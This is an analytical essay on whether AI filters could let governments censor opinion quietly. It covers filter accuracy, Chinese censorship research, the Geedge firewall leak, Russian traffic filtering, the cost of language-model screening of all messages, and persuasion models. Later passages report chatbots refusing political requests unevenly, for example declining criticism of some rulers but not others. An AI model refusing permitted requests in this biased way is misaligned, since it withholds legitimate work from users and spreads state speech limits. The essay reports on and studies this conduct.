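There is better evidence that the Chinese government treats the settings of platforms' algorithms as its business. Since March 2022, China's internet regulator has required major platforms to register recommendation systems that could affect public opinion, and to update the filings when the systems change. These systems help determine how far a post spreads, so the registry covers the kind of setting that could be used to suppress posts quietly. The filings suggest close supervision, but they don't show how often the state orders a platform to tighten or loosen a threshold.

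### Whether better models end the dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better AI will not end the dilemma. They expect real threats to remain rare, and they say more processing power cannot solve the statistical problem of detecting rare events. They also expect people to change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for, and officials to keep distorting the data they send to their superiors.

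Raising a filter's accuracy from 99% to 99.99% leaves the trade-off in place but removes 99 of every 100 wrong flags. Email spam filters have the same trade-off, and hardly anyone has given up email because they occasionally lose a message that mattered. Knowing that the trade-off exists is therefore little help in judging how much a ruler would suffer from it.

The argument about adaptation is stronger, because it gives a reason to think a filter will never reach 99.99%. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the filter blocks a word, people find another, and last month's training data becomes a poor guide to this month's posts. Language models may shorten the delay, but they must first detect the new word.

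A filter's accuracy may also be limited by disagreement over what is forbidden. Two censors will sometimes judge the same message differently, such as a joke about a leader's age. If they disagree about one message in a hundred, it isn't clear what it would mean for a filter to be right 99.99% of the time.

### Mistakes that nobody feels

The political damage in this argument comes mostly from people who know the system has wronged them, as someone in quarantine with a red code certainly does. If the 99% filter's 10 million daily mistakes were spread evenly over a billion users and each mistake blocked a harmless message, every user would lose one about every 100 days, often enough to become a common complaint. With the 99.99% filter, each user would lose one about every 27 years.

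Demotion makes mistakes less risky for a ruler, even with the worse filter. Someone whose dumpling recipe reaches 300 people instead of 900 will probably blame the recipe. If mistakes like this anger nobody, a ruler can lower the threshold a long way without provoking a backlash, which removes most of the dilemma for public posts. Some of it remains because a platform that demotes too many good recipes becomes dull, and people may leave. The dilemma also remains for private messages, because two people can easily discover that one of them never received what the other sent.

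A filter meant to shift opinion can also tolerate many more mistakes than one meant to find dissidents. The messages it targets are more common, so a larger share of its flags are correct. If 1 message in 100 expressed a view the government disliked, half of the 99% filter's flags would be correct. Missed messages also matter less, because one sympathetic post about a strike makes little difference to what the public reads, whereas one missed organiser may start a protest.

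Even a mediocre classifier might be good enough to quietly reshape opinion. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025) cites an earlier research system whose best F1 score on Weibo data was 0.634. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of targets that the classifier finds, and a perfect classifier scores 1. If 100 of 400 posts about a strike sympathised with the strikers, a filter that hid 60 of those and, by mistake, 30 of the others would have an F1 score of about 0.63. Readers would see 310 posts, 40 of them sympathetic, so the sympathetic share would fall from one in four to about one in eight. The research system had a different task, so its score might not carry over, but the example gives an idea of how inaccurate a filter could be and still change what readers see.

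The 30 wrongly hidden posts do little harm to the government's aim if they are a random selection, but in the accidental version of the scenario they might not be. Suppose a filter wrongly demotes 1% of harmless posts overall but 20% of harmless posts about hospitals, because so many of the hospital posts in its training data were complaints. Readers would gradually see fewer posts about hospitals, including praise for nurses and notices about opening hours, even though nobody had decided that they should. Users whose messages were blocked would complain, giving the ministry a reason to look for the fault, but users who never learn that their posts were demoted would not, so the fault could remain for years.

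## The case that censorship works without being hidden

Several researchers, most of whom study China, doubt that discovery is much of a danger to a filter, contrary to the arguments so far. Censorship in China is widely known, and many people there tolerate or support it. If people can know about a filter and still live within its limits, its success doesn't depend on whether the government can hide it.

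### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, distinguishes three ways of keeping people from information: fear, friction and flooding. Fear works through the threat of punishment. Friction makes information slower, more expensive or more tedious to get, and flooding buries it under other material. Suppose a factory poisons a river. The police could arrest the first people who post about it, which would frighten the rest. The government could also slow down the foreign website that has the story, or fill social media with posts about a flower festival until people lose track of the news about the river.

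Censorship through fear has to be public, because a threat can't deter people who haven't heard it. Friction and flooding can work whether or not people know about them. Someone who knows that a page is slow on purpose may still close it after ten seconds. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018), a draft study of Beijing students, puts the price of tools for getting round China's Great Firewall at between nothing and $25 a month. Only about 3% of the country's internet users regularly bought one.

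Flooding can be just as open. *Controlling China's Digital Ecosystem* (Pan, 2022) describes leaked data showing that Chinese officials wrote posts while posing as ordinary people to distract from sudden events. But the Communist Party also posts under its own name. By 2020 it had 25,313 affiliated accounts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and party or government accounts produced over 40% of the trending videos that researchers collected that spring. Much of this material is entertainment, local tourism and stories about ordinary people, which can hold viewers' attention even when they know who made it.

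The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman describe a stronger reason for rulers to hide what they do. Their "informational autocrats" stay in power mainly by persuading the public that they are competent, and use open violence sparingly. Most people cannot observe competence directly, so they judge it from their living standards and the news. The ruler has to buy the cooperation of a better-informed minority or silence it. Good news would reassure people less if everyone could see that bad news disappears because it is bad. In some economic models, though, even a known rule for withholding news can persuade.

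Such a ruler may not have to hide the filter, though. He can admit to it and say it serves a respectable purpose, such as protecting people from extremism. Then he only has to hide how often he uses it for something else.

### How censorship becomes ordinary

Tony Zirui Yang, a political scientist at Emory University (and a different researcher from Eddie Yang), thinks people accept Chinese censorship partly because it also covers ordinary, non-political material, a process called the normalisation of censorship. His dissertation, *Essays on Censorship and Public Opinion in Authoritarian Regimes* (2024), drew on around 28 million censored social media posts. Most of them had nothing to do with politically threatening subjects, according to PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff*, a summary of the article he later published in the *Journal of Politics*.

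He then ran two survey experiments in China. Some respondents saw only examples of political censorship, and others saw political and non-political examples together. Those who saw both kinds expressed more support for censorship and for the regime. PoliSciData reports the direction of these differences but not their size or the number of respondents, so normalisation may win over opponents, or it may slightly reassure people who never cared much.

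An invented example suggests why the mixture might matter. If a platform removes 1,000 posts a day and all of them criticise officials, a user whose post vanishes knows why. If it also removes 9,000 scams, adverts and celebrity rumours, it still removes the same 1,000 critical posts, but only one removal in ten is political, and a user who comes across a removal will probably assume an innocent reason.

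On this view, some of a filter's false positives could help the government by making removal look routine. That probably depends on whether people think the removals are reasonable. Few would mind if the filter removed a scam, but more would object if it removed a message to a sick relative.

Something similar seems to happen with arrests. In *Disguised Repression*, Pan, Xu and Xu asked why authoritarian governments charge opponents with non-political crimes. In their survey experiment, such charges lowered people's opinion of a dissident's morals and made them less willing to protest on the dissident's behalf and more supportive of repressing him or her.

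People can also accept a filter without knowing what it removes. In another part of the dissertation, Tony Zirui Yang examined Chinese social media articles about liberal democracies from 2018 to 2022. He found that the censors' main strategy was to keep people from learning about democratic institutions, rather than to make the West look bad. A user could know that posts disappear without knowing that some of them explain how other countries hold elections.

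### Citizens who flag posts

People may also accept censorship because they take part in it. PoliSciData's *How Citizen Reporting Makes Censorship Popular in China* summarises a second study by Tony Zirui Yang, in which over half of survey respondents in China said they had flagged online content for removal. Those who had were more likely to support the censors.

That correlation could mean that supporters of censorship flag more posts. To test this, he ran a preregistered experiment in which he built simulated social media pages and encouraged some respondents to report posts on them. Those he encouraged expressed significantly more support for the censorship apparatus afterwards.

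One possible explanation is that people who have helped to remove a post want to believe it deserved removal. Another is that respondents took the encouragement as a hint that the researcher approved of censorship, and answered accordingly. The figure of over half includes anyone who once reported a scam, so we can't tell from it how many people reported political posts.

*Participatory censorship*, a study of a queer-fantasy fan community on Chinese social media, suggests that people can take part in censorship without approving of it. The fans were unsure what the censors would allow, formed different ideas about it, and policed one another. They may have hoped to save the community by removing anything that might attract attention.

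User reports could also ease the shortage of good training data that Eddie Yang describes for a national filter. A fellow fan or a neighbour who understands a coded joke can flag it, giving the censor an example its own staff might have missed. The reports would be less useful if people also flagged their rivals and anyone who annoyed them.

### What students did with an open internet

If people mainly lacked access to information, giving them access should make a large difference. Chen and Yang tested this in a field experiment published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019.

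In November 2015, the researchers recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities, one of them among the best in the country. They set aside 331 who already used tools to get round the Great Firewall. They gave a random two-thirds of the other 1,476 a free 18-month subscription to a fast and reliable tool. They also encouraged a random two-thirds to read foreign news, including some students without the tool, to separate the effect of the encouragement from the effect of reading.

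Free access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students who received the tool without encouragement activated it, though setup took less than a minute. When Chen and Yang gave away subscriptions to a video streaming service in the same way, 86% of the recipients activated them within a week. Students who actively used the tool without encouragement spent more of their time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites.

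The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters that introduced blocked websites and pointed out that foreign outlets often reported sensitive events differently from Chinese ones. Their reading hardly changed. Over the next two months, they received four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer found on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Students who had activated the tool now spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on that site, compared with the 12.9 minutes a week that the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States spent on its website.

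The students were still reading more when the study ended in April 2017, about 13 months after the quizzes stopped. In the week when news broke of the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, they spent more than twice their usual time on the site. When the free subscriptions ran out, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew. Some of that demand was for Google and YouTube, since students who never read foreign news also wanted to keep access to them.

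The reading changed what students believed. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behiors?*, a Stanford research brief on the experiment, newly exposed students reported 21.3% lower trust in the Chinese government and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate study abroad, but were no more likely to plan to protest. In the 2018 draft, Chen and Yang combined knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and plans into one ranking of all the students. Access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th, a real but modest change.

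What the students learned also spread little to others. If one student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Suppose each person who learns of an event has five contacts as close as a roommate, and people who hear about it second-hand pass it on just as well. Each informed person then informs about 0.6 others, and the news reaches fewer than two further people on average before it stops spreading. Each person would need about eight such contacts for the news to keep spreading. Chen and Yang's own model likewise implies that the Firewall could survive even if many more students had free access.

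They attribute this to students underestimating the value of what they were missing. Pan similarly argues that people cannot demand what they do not know exists, and that those with more posts than they can read tend to assume they are seeing everything.

Chen and Yang's study is the best evidence that censorship can work in the open, because it recorded students' behaviour as well as their answers and ran long enough to show whether changes lasted. But it also shows how such control could fail. Chen and Yang calculate that if every student had received both access and encouragement, enough would have read foreign news for the whole student population to become informed. The government would presumably have noticed a campaign that large, and their model leaves out how it might respond.

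### Users who notice

Open censorship may even be safer for a government than quiet suppression. *User Experiences of Censorship in China* (Bruns, 2026) reports on research that Wenqing Cheng presented at a communication conference that June. Cheng ran focus groups and surveyed about 780 Weibo users. Users who received censorship notices tended to trust algorithms more, and those who trusted algorithms were more supportive of censorship. Shadowbans, a form of quiet suppression, were associated with lower trust and backfired once users noticed them.

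The surveys compared users at a single point in time, so they can't establish whether notices create trust or whether trusting users are more inclined to see a notice as fair. If notices do create trust, a government could send them for removals it can easily defend and suppress other content without notice. Users who regularly received notices might assume that the platform always told them when it acted.

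The main evidence on the other side comes from Guo and Kostka (2025), in *Knowing Is Disturbing*. In the summer of 2023, they gave each of 4,507 people in China one of nine versions of a story about the ordinary life of Xiao Zhang, a fictional character. Some versions mentioned digital surveillance, censorship or both, aimed either at everyone or at Xiao Zhang personally. Respondents then said how they would feel in that situation and what they thought of the government's digital policies.

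Learning about the control made people feel slightly worse, but it greatly reduced positive feelings such as security and significantly reduced support. The effects were weaker for censorship than for surveillance, and strongest when the control seemed aimed at the individual. Guo and Kostka had predicted that censorship would have weaker effects because people already have more experience of it, which fits the idea of normalisation.

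Guo and Kostka's findings are compatible with Tony Zirui Yang's, because respondents in the two sets of experiments learned different things about censorship. Support rose among Yang's respondents, who learned that it also covered harmless subjects, and fell among Guo and Kostka's, who learned about its intrusive and repressive side. Publicity might therefore strengthen or weaken support for a filter, depending on what it reveals.

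People can also stop accepting censorship when they urgently need information. During the Shanghai lockdown of 2022, according to Pan, users knew what the censors were doing and cited the censorship as evidence of the government's failings. Some Weibo users noticed that comments posted after midnight stayed up until the censors returned to work at 4 am. Sudden blocks can also provoke people who had tolerated years of gradual censorship. CIMA, an American organisation that supports independent media, describes how users of a banned joke-sharing app flooded two competitors with protest messages for a day.

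### Whether people meant what they said

Most of this evidence comes from people who might have had reasons to lie. *In Search of Self-Censorship* finds that people censor their answers to political surveys more in regimes where the executive faces no electoral competition. Chang and Manion (2021), in *Political Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, argue that ordinary citizens are more cautious at certain times and places, such as those activists use as rallying points. The same question could therefore get a more guarded answer one week than another.

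Chen and Yang tested for this with a list experiment. They showed half the students four bland statements and the other half the same four plus "I completely trust the central government of China". Students said only how many they agreed with, so nobody could tell what any individual thought of the government. An average of 2.0 in the first group and 2.3 in the second would mean that about 30% of the second group agreed with the extra statement.

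By this method, 69.7% of students did not completely trust the central government. When Chen and Yang put the statement directly to the students with the shorter list, 68.9% said the same. The two figures are close, which suggests that few students were hiding their distrust. But the reported p-value of 0.841 implies a margin of error of roughly eight points either way on the difference, so up to about one student in eleven could have been hiding it. This was also a single question put to university students in 2015, and the word "completely" made it easy to admit some distrust. The records of what the students read and paid for are harder to fake than survey answers.

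Guo and Kostka asked respondents about both Xiao Zhang's fictional situation and real government policy. Attitudes toward the fictional situation worsened much more. They suggest that people may have hidden their views of the real government, or that people who cannot escape a policy may find reasons to accept it. The two would look the same in a survey but have different consequences, since someone who is hiding an objection might act on it when that becomes safe.

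Insincere answers are only a limited problem for Tony Zirui Yang's experiments on normalisation. If all respondents exaggerated their support equally, the comparison between groups would still be valid. Reading only about political censorship should also have made people more afraid, and so more inclined to profess support, but that group professed less. Fear therefore seems unlikely to have produced this difference, though it could have raised the support reported in both groups. Bruns warns that respondents to Cheng's survey may have censored their own answers.

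### Countries with a free press

The evidence for acceptance comes almost entirely from China, where the Great Firewall has operated since 2003. Many of the students in Chen and Yang's experiment had grown up with it. But people in a country that has had a free press already know which newspapers they like and would notice if those papers disappeared. The experiment suggests that this would matter, because students who were in the habit of reading foreign news were willing to pay to keep their access.

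Journalists could also undo some of the normalisation. If a newspaper published a list of the political posts a filter had removed, its readers would be in roughly the same position as Tony Zirui Yang's less supportive respondents, who saw only political examples. The government could respond with a much longer list of scams the filter had removed. In Guo and Kostka's study, the people who reacted most strongly against digital control included those who often read foreign news or had lived abroad. Guo and Kostka also cite research from Germany, the United States and other countries in which people became less supportive of digital government tools after learning how the state could misuse them.

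Even so, people in free countries already accept spam filters and the removal of child abuse images, and most would object if these stopped. A government could extend such a system one defensible category at a time. The Chinese research makes it plausible that many people would go along with this, but it doesn't show how much they would accept while journalists were free to report on each extension.

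### What exposure would do

If this view is right, exposing a filter would not be enough to end its control. In Chen and Yang's experiment, newsletters about blocked sites had little effect until quizzes gave students a reason to read one of the sites. David Yang, the study's co-author, told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look," but the newsletters had already done that. The quizzes might not have worked without the newsletters, since every student encouraged by the quizzes had received the newsletters first.

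This makes the deliberate version of the scenario easier to achieve. A government could even admit that it sometimes used its filter for politics, as long as people regarded the filter as normal and had little interest in what it removed. In the earlier calculation with invented figures, dropping the concealment requirement raises the probability of the whole scenario from about 26% to about 37%, if the other figures stay the same. They might change, because opponents can campaign against a filter they know about.

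In the accidental version, acceptance of censorship could let a fault like the one that hides posts about hospitals go uncorrected, because even users who noticed that posts were missing might assume that the censors had a reason.

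## How much of a country's communication a filter can read

A filter can block messages without reading them, but it must read them to remove some opinions and let others through. How much it can read depends on where it sits. An internet provider's equipment handles nearly everything people send, but encryption hides most of the content. A platform can read whatever its servers hold in readable form. A chatbot's operator can read users' questions and also control the answers.

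### On the network

Suppose someone in China opens a foreign newspaper's article about a strike. Her browser looks up the site in DNS, the internet's directory of names, and then starts an encrypted connection. Her internet provider can usually read both the lookup and a field at the start of the connection that names the site, so it can identify the newspaper but not the article.

China's Great Firewall used to search unencrypted web traffic for forbidden words, according to *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026). As encryption spread, it also began to filter by the site name sent at the start of a connection. It also uses deep packet inspection, which examines the content and pattern of traffic as well as its address. The pattern can reveal a tool for getting round the Firewall even when the content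 is unreadable.

With these methods, a government can slow WhatsApp down or cut it off, but it cannot hide only the messages that sympathise with strikers.

Other governments can buy similar equipment. In September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of internal files leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, and a related state laboratory. Geedge's chief scientist is Fang Binxing, the "father of the Great Firewall", as Wu notes in *Geedge & MESA Leak*. InterSecLab, a research group that analysed the files, found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country InterSecLab could not identify. Geedge also develops such systems for regions of China, including Xinjiang.

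OSnews' *China is selling its Great Firewall censorship tools to countries* quotes InterSecLab's list of what the equipment can do. An operator can slow particular services, track mobile users' locations, identify people who use circumvention tools and give individuals reputation scores based on their online activity. Most of these capabilities concern who is communicating, where and by what means. But an operator can also infect users' devices with malware, which could expose messages on the device before they are encrypted. That would be practical for reading a few thousand people's messages, but probably not a whole country's.

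For *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built and ran a copy of Geedge's main product. They found quirks in the code that matched the Great Firewall's behaviour, which is unusually direct evidence of how a national filter works. The match is only partial, because the product corresponds to one of three known systems that tamper with DNS lookups for the Firewall, according to Risky Bulletin's *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*. The researchers also found the code badly put together and full of bugs, which people trying to get round the Firewall might be able to exploit.

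### Russia's attempt to close the gaps

Russia began with an open internet and has been adding controls. Every provider must install filtering boxes, known by the Russian initials TSPU, that only the state censorship agency, Roskomnadzor, can operate. Mediazona's *Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026) explains that the boxes can recognise a messaging app by its traffic and slow it by any percentage the agency chooses. The system now covers nearly 100% of the country's traffic, up from 80% in 2023, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet*.

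Coverage here means only that traffic passes through the boxes, whether or not anyone can read it. The boxes also can't always handle the volume. Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram* reports that they could handle 382 terabits per second in 2025 and that the government plans to raise this to 954 by 2030. When overloaded, they sometimes let everything through, and blocked services start working again.

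www1.ru's *RKN to Force AI to Filter Internet Traffic* (2026) reports that Roskomnadzor planned a machine-learning filter for 2026, with a budget of 2.27 billion roubles. CyberInsider puts this at about $25 million and says the filter would be part of the TSPU boxes. These reports describe only a plan. According to Digital Watch's *AI traffic filtering raises risks for foreign crypto platforms in Russia*, the filter is meant to enforce bans on websites and VPNs, services that send a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere. The AI would therefore mostly look for banned kinds of connection rather than for opinions.

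VPNs are difficult to stop because the best of them imitate ordinary web browsing, and blocking everything that looks similar would also cut off companies and banks. Roskomnadzor aims to block VPNs with 92% effectiveness by 2030, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that heavy spending has not produced the results the government wanted, partly because developers quickly release updates after each new block. In a March 2026 survey cited by Re: Russia, 36% of respondents said they used a VPN. Re: Russia estimates the share at 45% or more of adults, assuming that some people hid their use.

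If the target meant that 92% of those users lost access, about 4% of adults would still have a working VPN. That is close to the roughly 3% of Chinese internet users who regularly paid for such tools in Chen and Yang's study, and the Great Firewall has continued to operate despite them.

The Russian government has also tried to make more communication readable by issuing its own security certificates, which browsers use to check that they have reached the real site. Whoever controls the certificates can pose as the site and read the traffic. Re: Russia says that these certificates let Roskomnadzor see into connections that users believe are encrypted, but that they work properly only in Russian-made browsers.

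A bigger step is Max, the state-backed messaging app. Building managers outside Moscow must use it to contact residents, and schoolchildren and students have faced threats for refusing to install it. By one measure, it reaches half the population on an average day. But Mediazona cites reports that officials were buying separate phones just for Max because they assumed the security service could read everything on a phone that had it. Someone who uses Max for notices about the boiler and another app to talk to friends reveals very few opinions to the state, however many messages they send on Max.

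Moscow could go further and allow only approved services. It already does this during mobile internet shutdowns, with a list that began with 57 websites. Such a list would block most VPNs and bring more communication within the filter's reach, but people would almost certainly notice it. The shutdowns have left people unable to order taxis or pay by card, and the restrictions on Telegram have angered soldiers, businesses and people who previously had no interest in politics.

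### Inside Chinese platforms

The Chinese government has less need to break encryption, because most people in China use domestic platforms that can read their messages. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) lists laws and regulations going back to 1997 that specify what people may not publish online. The platforms have to enforce these rules on their users.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how the largest companies filter content. Tencent, which owns WeChat, has a system that checks text, images, audio and video. In Tencent's workplace products, the system can screen group chats, nicknames and internal announcements. A system from Baidu, the search engine company, blocks an item, slows its spread or sends it to a queue, depending on the score a classifier gives it. Both companies sell their tools to smaller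 ones. Much of this information comes from the companies' descriptions of their own products, which presumably overstate what the products can do.

Censorship can also cover services that foreign companies run in China. Citizen Lab found more than 60,000 censorship rules on eight search services available there, including Microsoft's Bing.

People still review the difficult cases. On Baidu's system, the AI sorts the material first, and human reviewers handle satire, coded language and anything that depends on context. Their decisions become training data. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements for content censors and found employers asking for "political acumen" and a strong sense of what might become news. The researchers expect the need for human reviewers to shrink as the technology improves, but in 2025 more than 3,000 recruitment companies were still supplying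 censorship staff.

### What the leaked dataset shows

The leaked dataset of 133,000 items and 38 categories shows one such system in more detail. Marc Hofer, who writes the NetAskari newsletter, found it on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) examined a small part of it. Each article came with the same instructions, telling a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and choose a category. When the researchers gave Baidu's chatbot the instructions and an article, it returned one of the categories in a format other software could read.

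Many of the categories are harmless, such as culture and sports. The three with the highest priority cover military affairs, social developments and current politics. "Social developments" includes emergencies and complaints about living conditions, which have often caused public anger online. The sorting was not always consistent, since articles about officials sentenced for corruption appeared under both social developments and current politics.

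The dataset shows that someone was using, or preparing to use, a language model to sort political material automatically, but not that the model deleted anything. The stated purpose in its instructions was "public opinion monitoring", and the items China Media Project describes were published articles, not private messages. Nobody has established who built the dataset or whether the government ordered it. China Media Project sometimes writes as though the dataset belonged to Baidu, but also says it could not confirm this.

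### What it would cost to read everything

A government could probably afford to have a language model read every message its citizens send. Suppose 1.4 billion people each send 50 messages a day, and each message is 30 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes). That makes 70 billion messages and 2.1 trillion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, reading them would cost $210,000 a day.

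In their study of chatbots, Ablove and colleagues report a price of $2.19 per million tokens for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. That price was for text the model writes, which usually costs more than text it reads, so it is probably a high estimate of the current price of reading messages. At that price, the total is $4.6 million a day.

The model also needs instructions. If they were 1,000 tokens long and the operator repeated them with every message, the model would process 72.1 trillion tokens a day. For comparison, Law cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that China spent $198.5 billion on internal security in 2019.

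| What the model reads | Price per million tokens | Cost per year | Share of the 2019 security estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | $0.10 | $77 million | 0.04% |
| Messages only | $2.19 | $1.7 billion | 0.8% |
| Messages, each with full instructions | $0.10 | $2.6 billion | 1.3% |
| Messages, each with full instructions | $2.19 | $58 billion | 29% |

Even a rich government would hesitate at the cost in the last row, but it could avoid most of it by sending the model a hundred messages with each set of instructions. The total would fall to 2.8 trillion tokens a day, or about $2.2 billion a year at the higher price ($1.60 per person). A cheap classifier could also discard the obviously harmless messages first.

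These figures leave out images, voice messages, video and the model's output. They also assume enough computing power to process about 32 million tokens a second, but American export controls have limited China's access to advanced chips since 2022.

Human reviewers could easily cost more than the model. If the model sent them 1% of messages and each reviewer checked 2,880 a day, about 243,000 reviewers would be needed every day. Paying each an assumed $10,000 a year would cost $2.4 billion, about 30 times the cheapest estimate in the table. The cost of having the model read messages is therefore a weak reason to doubt the scenario. A better reason is the number of messages people would still have to read, which depends on how often the model is wrong or unsure.

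### Chatbots at home and abroad

A chatbot service must read a question to answer it, so a filter inside the service doesn't have to break encryption. The filter can also influence tasks that censors of public posts didn't reach, such as drafting a letter or translating a leaflet. China had more than 600 million chatbot users and 188 approved providers by 2024, according to Ablove and colleagues.

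China regulates a chatbot's training data as well as the finished chatbot. Ryan and colleagues describe a national standard that requires developers to exclude any data source if more than 5% of it is "illegal or undesirable information".

In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues tested five Chinese chatbot services with 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. They intercepted the data between their own browser and each service to find out where the blocking happened. The services blocked some questions immediately and blocked other material while the chatbot searched the web or wrote its answer. They blocked questions very consistently but answers much less so. Sometimes nearly all of a forbidden answer had reached the user's computer before the block took effect. The operators had evidently failed to train the models to avoid writing such answers entirely,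 so they added older kinds of filter.

A company can also change its chatbot's answers for everyone at once. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, quoted by Global Voices, found that in early 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model discussed China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea in detail. After an update about four months later, its answers were less detailed and defended the official position more firmly.

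In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models from China, the United States and elsewhere. They varied only whether each political request concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China. They also reacted more strongly to requests to organise people than to requests for criticism, and were cautious even about peaceful rallies in support of the government. This fits a state that worries more about people organising than about the opinions they hold. But the models also refused some requests for criticism that didn't involve organising anyone.

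The difference between requests about China and requests about other places also appeared in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Restrictions that developers train into such a model could remain when people use it in countries where the original rules don't apply.

American chatbots show a related pattern. In July 2026, the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body set up by Meta, published a test of ten commercial models. *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the board made seven kinds of political request in English, as a user in Australia might. The models were much more willing to criticise the authorities in countries such as Chile, Japan and the United Kingdom than in countries that punish criticism, such as Cambodia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. For example, Anthropic's Claude would write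 a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one about the king of Thailand or China's leader.

The board could not determine the cause. The models may have learned the bias from their training text, or the companies may have been cautious about legal risks. A study in *Nature* that May added to the evidence that censored Chinese training text makes Western chatbots more evasive. ChatGPT's answer in English was that China is not generally considered a democracy, while its answer in Chinese was that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that any government had tried to cause this.

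A government's restrictions can affect what people read in countries it doesn't control, even without a filter on their networks. This reach is limited because the government cannot read those people's messages or choose which messages to stop.

### What stays out of reach

End-to-end encryption is the clearest technical limit on what a filter can read. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can read the message, not the company that carries it. A state can respond by blocking the app. Geedge helped Myanmar's military government block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Blocking an app stops the messages without revealing their contents, and every user knows the app has stopped working.

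A filter on the phone itself could get around encryption by checking a message before the app encrypts it. The idea is older than today's AI. Ablove and colleagues mention research from 2011 on TOM-Skype, the Chinese version of Skype, which did most of its filtering on users' computers. A government that could make everyone install its messaging app could in principle do the same while truthfully saying that messages are encrypted. It would still have to stop people from using other apps for the conversations it wanted to filter.

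Foreign services are a smaller gap in China than in Russia, because fewer people in China are used to them. Offline speech is a gap everywhere, because a filter can't delete a conversation over dinner or a blank sheet of paper at a protest. But people at dinner often talk about what they have read on their phones, so a filter could still affect which subjects come up.

### What would settle the claim

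This evidence suggests that a filter can read almost all written messages on China's domestic platforms. The Russian state does not yet have that reach. It can interfere with almost any connection but can read much less. The leak gives good evidence that governments in the countries that bought Geedge's equipment can block services and identify users, but little evidence that they can sort encrypted messages by opinion.

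It would help to know what share of people's political conversation a filter can read. If someone sends 20 messages about politics a week, 15 of them on an encrypted app the filter can't read, it misses three-quarters of them even if it reads everything else that person sends. Researchers could estimate the share from volunteers' records of which apps they used for which subjects, though the most cautious people would be the least likely to volunteer.

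They could also send matched messages between pairs of test accounts and record which ones arrived. The WeChat user whose joke disappeared did this by accident with a single message. By sending thousands of messages that expressed the same opinion in different words, they could test whether the filter recognised the opinion or only certain phrases. To show that a language model reads all private messages, rather than the few that a keyword list picks out, someone would probably need a platform's internal processing records. In Russia, the most useful figure would be how many people have moved their private conversations to Max, because installation figures include the officials with a second phone.

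## Whether leaving things out can change what people believe

Even a filter that reads every message might fail to change anyone's mind, because people who know it removes bad news can discount the good news that remains. In economic models, how well this protects them depends mainly on whether they know what the filter removes.

### A filter whose rule everyone knows

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether a speaker can persuade a rational listener who knows the speaker arranged the evidence to suit himself. Their main example is a prosecutor who decides what to investigate before he faces a judge. The same numbers apply if a government takes the prosecutor's place and its citizens take the judge's.

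Suppose a country has 100 ministers, and 30 of them are competent. Citizens know the proportion but not the names, so they give each minister a 0.3 chance of being competent. They support a minister when they put that chance at 0.5 or above. They therefore support nobody if they hear nothing more, but would support the 30 competent ministers if they heard everything.

A filter can do better for the government than either. It lets through the good reports about the 30 competent ministers and removes the bad reports about some of the 70 incompetent ones, so that those ministers look competent too. If q is the share of incompetent ministers who look competent, then 30 + 70q ministers look competent, and the chance that any one of them is competent is 30 / (30 + 70q). This is at least 0.5 as long as q is at most 3/7. When q is 3/7, 30 incompetent ministers look as good as the 30 competent ones.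 Citizens then support 60 of the 100 ministers, even though they know half of those 60 are incompetent, because each one's chance of being competent still meets their standard of 0.5.

Their average belief is still 0.3, because they give 60 ministers a 0.5 chance and 40 ministers no chance, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the only limit on persuading rational people is that their beliefs must average out to where they started. The government therefore can't win support for more than 60% of ministers. People must give a minister at least a 0.5 chance to support them, and the average must stay at 0.3, so the largest possible share is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

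If the public knows the rule, the filter can easily remove too much. Suppose it protected 40 of the incompetent ministers instead of 30. Only 30 of the 70 ministers who looked competent (43%) would actually be competent, so citizens would withdraw their support from all 70. A government with a well-understood filter therefore has to let a good deal of bad news through.

The model assumes that the government can't hide a result after seeing it, but a censor can. Citizens who suspected the government of breaking its own rule would trust the good reports less. An automatic filter that always applied a published rule might reassure them, but few governments would want to publish its rule.

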